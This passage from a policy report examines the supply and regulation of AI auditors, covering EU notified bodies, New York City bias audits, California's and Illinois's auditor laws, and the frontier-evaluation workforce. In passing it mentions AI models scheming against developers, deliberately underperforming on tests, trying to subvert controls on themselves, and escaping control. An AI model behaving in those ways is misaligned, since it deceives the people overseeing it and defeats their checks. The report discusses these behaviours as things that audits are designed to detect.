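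Team-NB had been making this point for some time. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported its warning that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI devices. Its members would gain from an easier designation process, so they have a reason to sound alarmed. But they have been through a similar process before, and the timetable supports their warning. If designation starts in early 2027, authorities and notified bodies will have about 18 months to complete the designations and the first assessments of medical AI.

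The amendments try to speed this up in two ways. First, where the product law provides for it, an organisation can make a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. Second, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can check AI requirements under their existing designation, if the authorities have already examined their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The law's preamble describes this as a power lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end six months before the rules for products apply. But the article gives only a deadline for applying, so existing bodies may be able to continue these checks while they wait for a decision.

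Assessors could be scarcer for biometric systems, because the rules apply eight months earlier and no existing group of notified bodies has the temporary power to assess these systems. If the harmonised standards are not ready by December 2027 either, the firm with the stadium cameras would be unable to assess itself and might find nobody else to do it.

### The PIP breast implants

The history of medical devices shows how notified bodies can fail and what happened when the EU tightened the rules. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. About 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received its implants before the French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010.

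The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier that had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records during that period.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that the system existed to protect patients,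 but left the conditions for claiming damages from a notified body to national law.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women with the same implants could therefore have different rights against the same assessor, depending on which country's court heard the claim.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, but it doesn't specify when someone harmed by a certified system can claim. Under Annex VII, assessors have better tools than TÜV Rheinland used when it audited the breast implant maker PIP, including tests of the AI system during periodic audits, but they don't have to arrive unannounced. A provider could still show its assessor one model and sell a cheaper one. This would be much the same fraud as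 PIP's, and easier to hide because there would be no physical materials to move before an inspection.

### The shortage of medical assessors

The PIP scandal helped to produce the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The regulation requires better clinical evidence and surprise audits at least once every five years, and it subjects more kinds of device to outside assessment. It also made every notified body apply again for designation, under closer scrutiny, and the number of notified bodies fell while their work increased.

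In 2017, just under 60 notified bodies worked under the EU's old medical device rules. When the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had been designated under it. The number later reached 40, as reported in Medtech Insight's *Notified Body Designations Under The MDR Hit The 40 Mark*, and was about 50 by 2025, still below the 2017 total after some eight years.

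Manufacturers had to replace nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules, most of which were due to expire in 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received fewer than 2,000 new certificates. A certificate covering both the quality system and the product commonly took 13 to 18 months. Notified bodies blamed part of the delay on manufacturers, many of which they said applied late or sent incomplete files.

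The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadlines. If their manufacturers applied for new certificates by May 2024, devices with old certificates could stay on sale until the end of 2027 for the higher risk classes and the end of 2028 for the rest. This prevented hospitals from running out of devices, but it also kept products approved under the weaker rules in use for several more years.

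The precedent is inexact because the AI Act adds requirements for a fairly small group of products, whereas the medical regulation covered a whole industry. But for medical AI, the same notified bodies will certify products under both laws. When the AI requirements arrive in August 2028, these bodies will still be finishing the backlog of older devices, which has deadlines in December 2027 and December 2028. A body that needs 13 to 18 months for a medical certificate today is unlikely to become faster when it also has to examine training data.

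### External evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The Act instead requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate those models and reduce their risks. The Act itself does not require them to hire outsiders for this.

The requirement for outside assessors comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do.

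Under the safety chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, such as biological weapons, and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The signatory must give the evaluator enough access, information and time.

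This test is much weaker than the one for notified bodies, so the stadium camera firm would face a more carefully vetted assessor than a company training one of the world's most powerful models. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets the test, and no authority approves evaluators in advance or keeps a list of them. There is no equivalent of Article 31's ban on consultancy. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can question a developer's choice, but probably only after the evaluation.

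A signatory can skip the external evaluation if its model is no riskier than a similar model that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early and, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

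The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work and a developer should not have to wait indefinitely for one to become free. But it lets the developer judge both whether the candidates are qualified and how much the lack of an external evaluator matters. A company that offered poor terms, or started its search when every good evaluator was busy, could go without external evaluation and still have a plausible excuse. The AI Office could check the excuse by asking which evaluators had applied and why the company had turned them down.

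## US laws that register auditors or require audits

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's notified bodies. Some American laws require companies to hire an AI auditor and others set rules for who may work as one, but none of the main laws does both. New York City and Illinois require audits without approving the auditors. California will keep a register of auditors and recognise some of them as experts, but the laws behind these schemes don't require any AI company to hire one. Virginia considered licensing auditors but opted for a study instead.

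### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect on 5 July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

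The test is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The men's selection rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Auditors do the same for racial and ethnic groups. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, at some risk of a discrimination claim under other laws.

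The city doesn't license the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also don't settle how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Gerchick and colleagues report that audit providers had trouble getting data and feared that such loose rules would let bad actors pick whatever data looked best.

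Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the legal tests. They still list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the unsolved problems. If software can do the calculations, an auditor's skill lies mainly in judging the data, and the city has no way to check for that skill in advance.

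### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study can't show how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool this way. One that treats its software's score as just another factor may not need an audit, and an outsider can't distinguish it from an employer that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

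In a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many employers broke it. As far as the researchers could tell, the city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

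The published numbers are less reassuring than they look. The students found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. But a fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups, and employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Missing data can also change a result. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. That is the worst case, but when Gerchick and colleagues considered the possible effects of missing data, they found that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

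The New York State Comptroller was harsher in a December 2025 audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools.

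Licensing auditors might have prevented some of the 17 problems, to the extent that auditors rather than employers caused them. But employers would still have decided whether they needed an audit, and complaints would still have been misrouted. The city also needed a public list of audits and someone able to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### California's designated verifiers

California started with the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of expertise for AI auditors, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires some of them to register. The two legislators had agreed to make the bills work together, as McNerney's office announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

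Both bills changed so much that many online summaries are wrong. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for example, puts the text of the final law under a summary of a state commission that the law doesn't create. The March 2025 draft would have given developers immunity from civil claims over AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026 the bill had changed to propose an AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum based on California law and a more demanding one for best practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source.

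The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. Dropping the immunity was probably the more important change, because immunity would have given every developer a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

Under SB 813 as signed, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, designates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). These are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check their claims.

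The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks, employs or hires people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Independence means that the IVO doesn't depend on the company for its operations or management, and that the company doesn't control its conclusions. The IVO may accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result of the assessment.

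The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

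This is a sensible list, but the law leaves the agency to decide how serious a lapse must be and who investigates it.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and discloses any changes to its application details or to governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security information if it explains why, but must keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to reveal what it found at any AI company, so the Legislature may not learn whether the AI systems examined were safe.

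The law also doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. A company may still want to, partly for marketing and partly because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The 2028 deadline applies to the criteria and procedures, but the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. If designations start in early 2028, the first annual reports can't arrive before early 2029.

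### Which audits need a registered auditor in California

AB 1405 has more force because, from 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" for an AI system or model that are needed to comply with state law.

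Whether an audit is covered therefore depends on what the auditor examines. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. That would have left out nearly all frontier AI audits, because California's law on frontier models doesn't require any. The final wording also covers audits that a company buys voluntarily.

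If a frontier developer hires a firm to check whether it follows the safety framework that California makes it publish, that is a covered audit, because the law requires both the framework and the controls behind it. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably falls outside the definition, since it examines the model rather than the company's controls. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably does too, unless the certifier also assesses controls that state law requires. The boundary is blurry because the same risk records can be used for both certification and legal compliance. An audit that concerns only New York or Illinois law should need no registration, since auditors register by listing the California laws under which they work.

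It is less clear whether the ban covers a company's internal auditors. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, that might include a developer's own compliance team. Legislators presumably did not intend this, and the agency can adopt regulations to clarify it.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its name and contact details, the relevant California laws, any certifications or accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a registration number. The law does not require applicants to pass a test or hold accreditation. An auditor must assign a team that collectively has the necessary skills, but the agency will mostly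 find out whether it did so after someone complains.

The conduct rules are stricter:

- An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not audit anything that it substantially designed, built or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months in a job with a substantial role in the matter under audit.
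- Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

An earlier draft would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final rule has no waiting period, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

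The auditor gives its report to the client, not to the state or the public. The report must include the results, the evidence behind them, possible fixes, and the audit's limits, such as systems the auditor couldn't see. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditing firms may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can choose whether to investigate. It can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy. The agency keeps misconduct reports until ten years after the auditor's registration ends, which could reveal a pattern that no single client would notice.

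### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies (Governing, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026).

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold does not measure ability, so a company that trained very capable models with fewer operations could be exempt.

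Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on its risk assessments when it releases a model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons, acting without human supervision or escaping control. Because the company writes its own framework, it sets most of the audit criteria itself, so a developer that makes modest promises could get a cleaner report than one that makes ambitious ones.

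Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though no agreed standard for frontier AI audits exists yet. Neither the auditor nor the client may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike California, Illinois does not explicitly ban auditors from checking their own work, and it has no rule about people moving between the auditor and the client. It does require the auditor to report any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

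The developer decides who is competent to audit it, and no official approves the choice. The attorney general can sue later if the choice was plainly bad. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The threat of fines may deter a developer from hiring an obvious amateur, but it is less likely to prevent the hiring of a respectable firm that lacks the right specialists.

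The formal access rules are fairly generous. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for the most sensitive secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to document or defend its conclusions.

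The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved and explain the methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy, so the company controls much of what the regulator can read.

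The Illinois law requires developers to retain an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could take a while. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now, because it expects few to meet the law's competence and independence requirements at first.

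### Federal rules and the Illinois law

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Under SB 315, a developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency has recognised it as suitable. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would also break Illinois law.

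In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins noted. This review is not an independent audit, so it should not meet the test. The White House accord comes closer, but it sets no comparable terms for its auditors. Congress could settle the matter by writing an audit requirement into federal law, but if it didn't say who may audit, the federal law would have the same gap as the Illinois law.

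### Virginia's study of licensing

Virginia came closest to licensing organisations that assess AI systems. As introduced, HB 797 would have let them apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for a licence, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only ordered a study. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom (2026), the group behind California's SB 813, celebrated it as the first state law to advance the idea of independent verification organisations.

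The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires the commission, which advises legislators, to assess whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. The commission must consider how serious the risks from AI are, whether anyone can measure them, which standards and methods already exist, what other states do, and what a scheme would cost. It has to examine licensing, and whether a state agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework.

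The report was due by 1 November 2026, and the commission doesn't appear to have published it yet. Its order of questions is better than the one most legislators have followed, because a licence to measure risks is of little use if nobody can measure them.

### Audits before auditors

The main dates show how poorly the states' schemes fit together.

| Date | Duty to hire an auditor | Checks on auditors |
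|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools | None |
| 1 November 2026 | | Virginia's report on a possible licensing scheme is due |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers | California's deadline for publishing IVO criteria |
| 1 January 2029 | | California's register opens, and unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits |

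New York City has required audits for more than three years without a scheme for approving auditors. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on the day California must publish its IVO criteria, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated anyone. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors even earlier, by the end of 2026.

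California's register may unintentionally help Illinois. The two states' laws on frontier developers are so similar that a company will probably want a single audit to cover both. From 2029, such an audit would need an auditor on California's register. Illinois would get auditors who have disclosed their methods and must follow California's conduct rules, at least in that part of the work. But it would still get no examination of their competence, and the benefit would come only after the first year of Illinois audits.

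### Cost, immature standards and the state's seal

The clearest objection to registration is the cost. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate was for the July 2025 draft, so the final law may cost more or less. To offset this, the bill charges auditors an annual fee capped at the reasonable cost of the scheme.

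This protects taxpayers but could be hard on auditors. If 50 of them split $5 million in costs, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small non-profit might stop doing covered audits, and some of the best technical evaluators are small non-profits. Illinois avoids this problem by charging the cost of running its law to the large frontier developers, who can easily afford it.

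Another objection is that the state is setting rules for a field that hasn't agreed on its methods. The British government had the same worry when it decided against certifying audit methods. California's legislators tried to leave room for change. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the agency must regularly review its criteria for IVOs. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but their employers would gain from lenient criteria. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary, flexible framework, and he argues that California has to act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. The flexibility is useful while audit methods are unsettled, but it also means that the first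 designations may rest largely on the agency's judgement.

Both laws try to prevent people from mistaking registration for approval. The agency must state on its website that registering an auditor is not an endorsement, and that publishing criteria for IVOs does not mean the state recommends any AI system. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both bills, said that together they form a "thoughtful and durable framework".

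Customers may not see the disclaimers, because the law requires every advertisement for covered audits to display the auditor's registration number but doesn't require the disclaimer to appear beside it. A customer who sees the number will reasonably assume that the state has checked the firm's competence. That should be true of an IVO, but an ordinary registered auditor may have done no more than fill in the form and pay the fee.

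## How many qualified auditors exist and how many are needed

California's register of AI auditors won't open until 2029, so for now only partial counts are available. About 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain alone, but most of them have probably never examined a frontier model. The organisations that test frontier models for dangerous behaviour employ perhaps a few hundred people in total. A hospital can probably find a supplier to check its scheduling software, but the six signatories of the White House accord have far fewer auditors to choose from.

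### Britain's assurance industry

The UK government estimated in its 2025 roadmap that at least 524 companies worked in Britain's AI assurance market, which would mean an average of about 24 employees each. In 2024 the market produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, the value of its output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. The government found that the market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

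The count is generous because the government's definition of assurance includes work by AI developers and companies that use AI, as well as by outside specialists, who make up a relatively small part of the market. Many of the 12,500 people presumably work for firms that also build AI, or sell software tools and advice rather than audits. The roadmap also counts 161 UK-based assurance firms but doesn't explain how they relate to the 524, and neither figure shows how many people could lead an audit.

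Both counts also predate ISO/IEC 42006 and most of the accreditations that certifiers have announced, so Britain probably has more auditors of AI management systems now than it had then.

The British government thinks the country's AI assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would take growth of about 30% a year. If output per worker stayed at its 2024 level, the industry would need roughly 230,000 people, 18 times as many as it has. British assurance firms, especially small ones, already report trouble finding and keeping people with the right skills, so the forecast reflects the government's hopes more than the likely supply of auditors.

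### Frontier evaluators

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated from public information about the main organisations that "only a few hundred" people were working full time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. It listed 21 to 50 staff at METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

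Both have since grown, though it is hard to say by how much. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. That is at least 32 people, still within the earlier range. METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) mentions new researchers from leading PhD programmes and contractors who became full-time employees. The contractors were already doing some of the work, so hiring them added less capacity than hiring new people would have.

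Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a three-person San Francisco office, which Apollo aims to grow to more than ten people by the end of the year, and plans for an office in Washington. But Apollo's researchers now prioritize understanding how scheming arises over evaluating existing models, and another team builds and sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents. Doubling Apollo's staff might therefore not double the number of audits it could do.

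The estimate of a few hundred leaves out people who could do part of a frontier audit, such as academics, security testers and accounting firms' specialists in internal controls. It also leaves out AI companies' safety staff, who may well be the largest group of qualified people. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models. However, the estimate includes more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, whom a developer cannot simply hire.

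The field is also concentrated in the United States and Britain. In December 2025, eight organisations, all based in these two countries, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards among evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Chinese developers would probably need their own workforce of auditors to get the same audits as American developers, because security laws in both China and the United States restrict what foreign auditors may see.

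### The skills an audit team needs

A frontier audit covers a company's models and software, computing hardware and decision-making, so it needs people with different skills. They have to rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check the results, attack the safeguards, and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. Another specialist might trace how the company used its computing power, because a large unexplained gap could hide a training run. Others read the records of release decisions and interview staff to check whether the company followed its rules. If the audit covers biological weapons, the team also needs a biologist who can judge whether a model's answer would really help anyone.

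Audits of ordinary AI products need a similar mix on a smaller scale. A study by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that every AI auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the client's industry, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit governance also need leadership skills and a grasp of strategy, while technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex AI systems. Relevant courses are often expensive or of little practical use to auditors, so firms teach their own staff. Certificates in AI governance, cybersecurity and internal audit each cover part of the job.

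Chiodo's rule that an audit team should match the development team role for role would make staffing much harder. The rule has some merit, because someone who has never prepared training data will not know which shortcuts people are tempted to take when preparing it. It applies to roles rather than individuals, so perhaps a dozen auditors could in principle cover a company with thousands of employees. But each would need a different specialty, and an organisation with 30 staff is unlikely to employ all of these specialists.

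Financial auditors don't need a counterpart for every job at the client, because they take samples and call in specialists for questions such as the value of a pension fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar approach, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and subcontractors supply the missing expertise. This seems more practical than Chiodo's rule, provided the lead auditor knows enough to notice which experts are missing.

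### Why qualified people are scarce

Pay is the most obvious cause. METR's job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. METR is funded by donations, so few organisations of its kind could match this. AI companies recruit from the same pool and can also offer shares or try to buy a whole firm of specialists. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire reportedly declined.

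Many experts in frontier AI own shares in a frontier company, often because they used to work there, and an auditor should not profit when the client does well. Some developers are still private, so their former employees can't easily sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding everyone who owns shares could leave too few auditors. It suggests barring lead auditors from owning shares in the client and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. This keeps more people available but makes the team appear somewhat less independent.

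Legal risk may also discourage firms from offering audits. A small evaluator might charge a few hundred thousand dollars for an audit, but it could be sued for many times that if its findings hurt the client's share price or a model it examined later causes serious harm. A sensible firm might then refuse to audit the riskiest models, which need it most. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a law that protects auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. The law needs careful drafting, because if it also shielded the developer, nobody would have to pay for the harm.

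Unclear standards waste the time of available evaluators, who mostly negotiate a separate confidential contract with each developer. They also lose time to tight limits on how many questions they may put to a model, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that the developer changes halfway through an evaluation. Universities and professional bodies can't easily design a course for future auditors because there is no agreement on what a frontier audit involves. Common contract terms and better testing facilities could add capacity without new hiring.

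### How effort rises with the AI Assurance Level

The number of auditors needed depends heavily on what they are expected to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough costs for each of its four AI Assurance Levels "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
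| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Some of the system's inner workings, safety documents, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision in the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

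At AAL-1, a single small team looks for obvious problems and largely relies on the company's statements for the rest. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second model the company didn't mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

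AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check whether staff followed the release rules, and look for signs that a model performed badly on purpose. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the rest.

AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Several auditors work with the company for years, follow its training runs as they happen and may investigate anything that worries them. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. More than one team, with no shared dependencies, verifies the same claims, and some specialists destructively test hardware samples for tampering. Duplicating the work takes many qualified people, who are scarce. An audit this strict might one day be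 used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Under the proposal's forecast, AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 would possibly follow by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. That timetable looks optimistic. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would each examine part of the company's work. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says the assessors will have some of the same internal resources as its own researchers. This access has some features of AAL-2, but each assessor is looking at a narrow question.

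Even a narrow question about AI systems can take a lot of work to answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years if they work full time. They will study only whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.

The proposal's minimum price for a whole AAL-2 audit is $1 million, which would buy roughly two person-years of specialist work. This estimate is based on the budget of AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for frontier audits and whose researchers helped to write the proposal. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations (Fortune, January 2026), or about $460,000 per person per year with overheads. An AAL-2 audit that covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, information security and company decisions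 at the depth of Apollo's pilot would therefore cost several times the minimum.

### An illustrative estimate of capacity

Nobody has measured how much auditing the existing specialists could do in a year. The following calculation uses assumed numbers and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

Suppose that 300 people work in frontier evaluation. They also do research, build tools and raise money, so assume that 40% of their time is free for audits. Assume that conflicts of interest, such as shares in the client or a recent job there, rule out a fifth of that time. The annual supply is then:

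300 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 96 person-years

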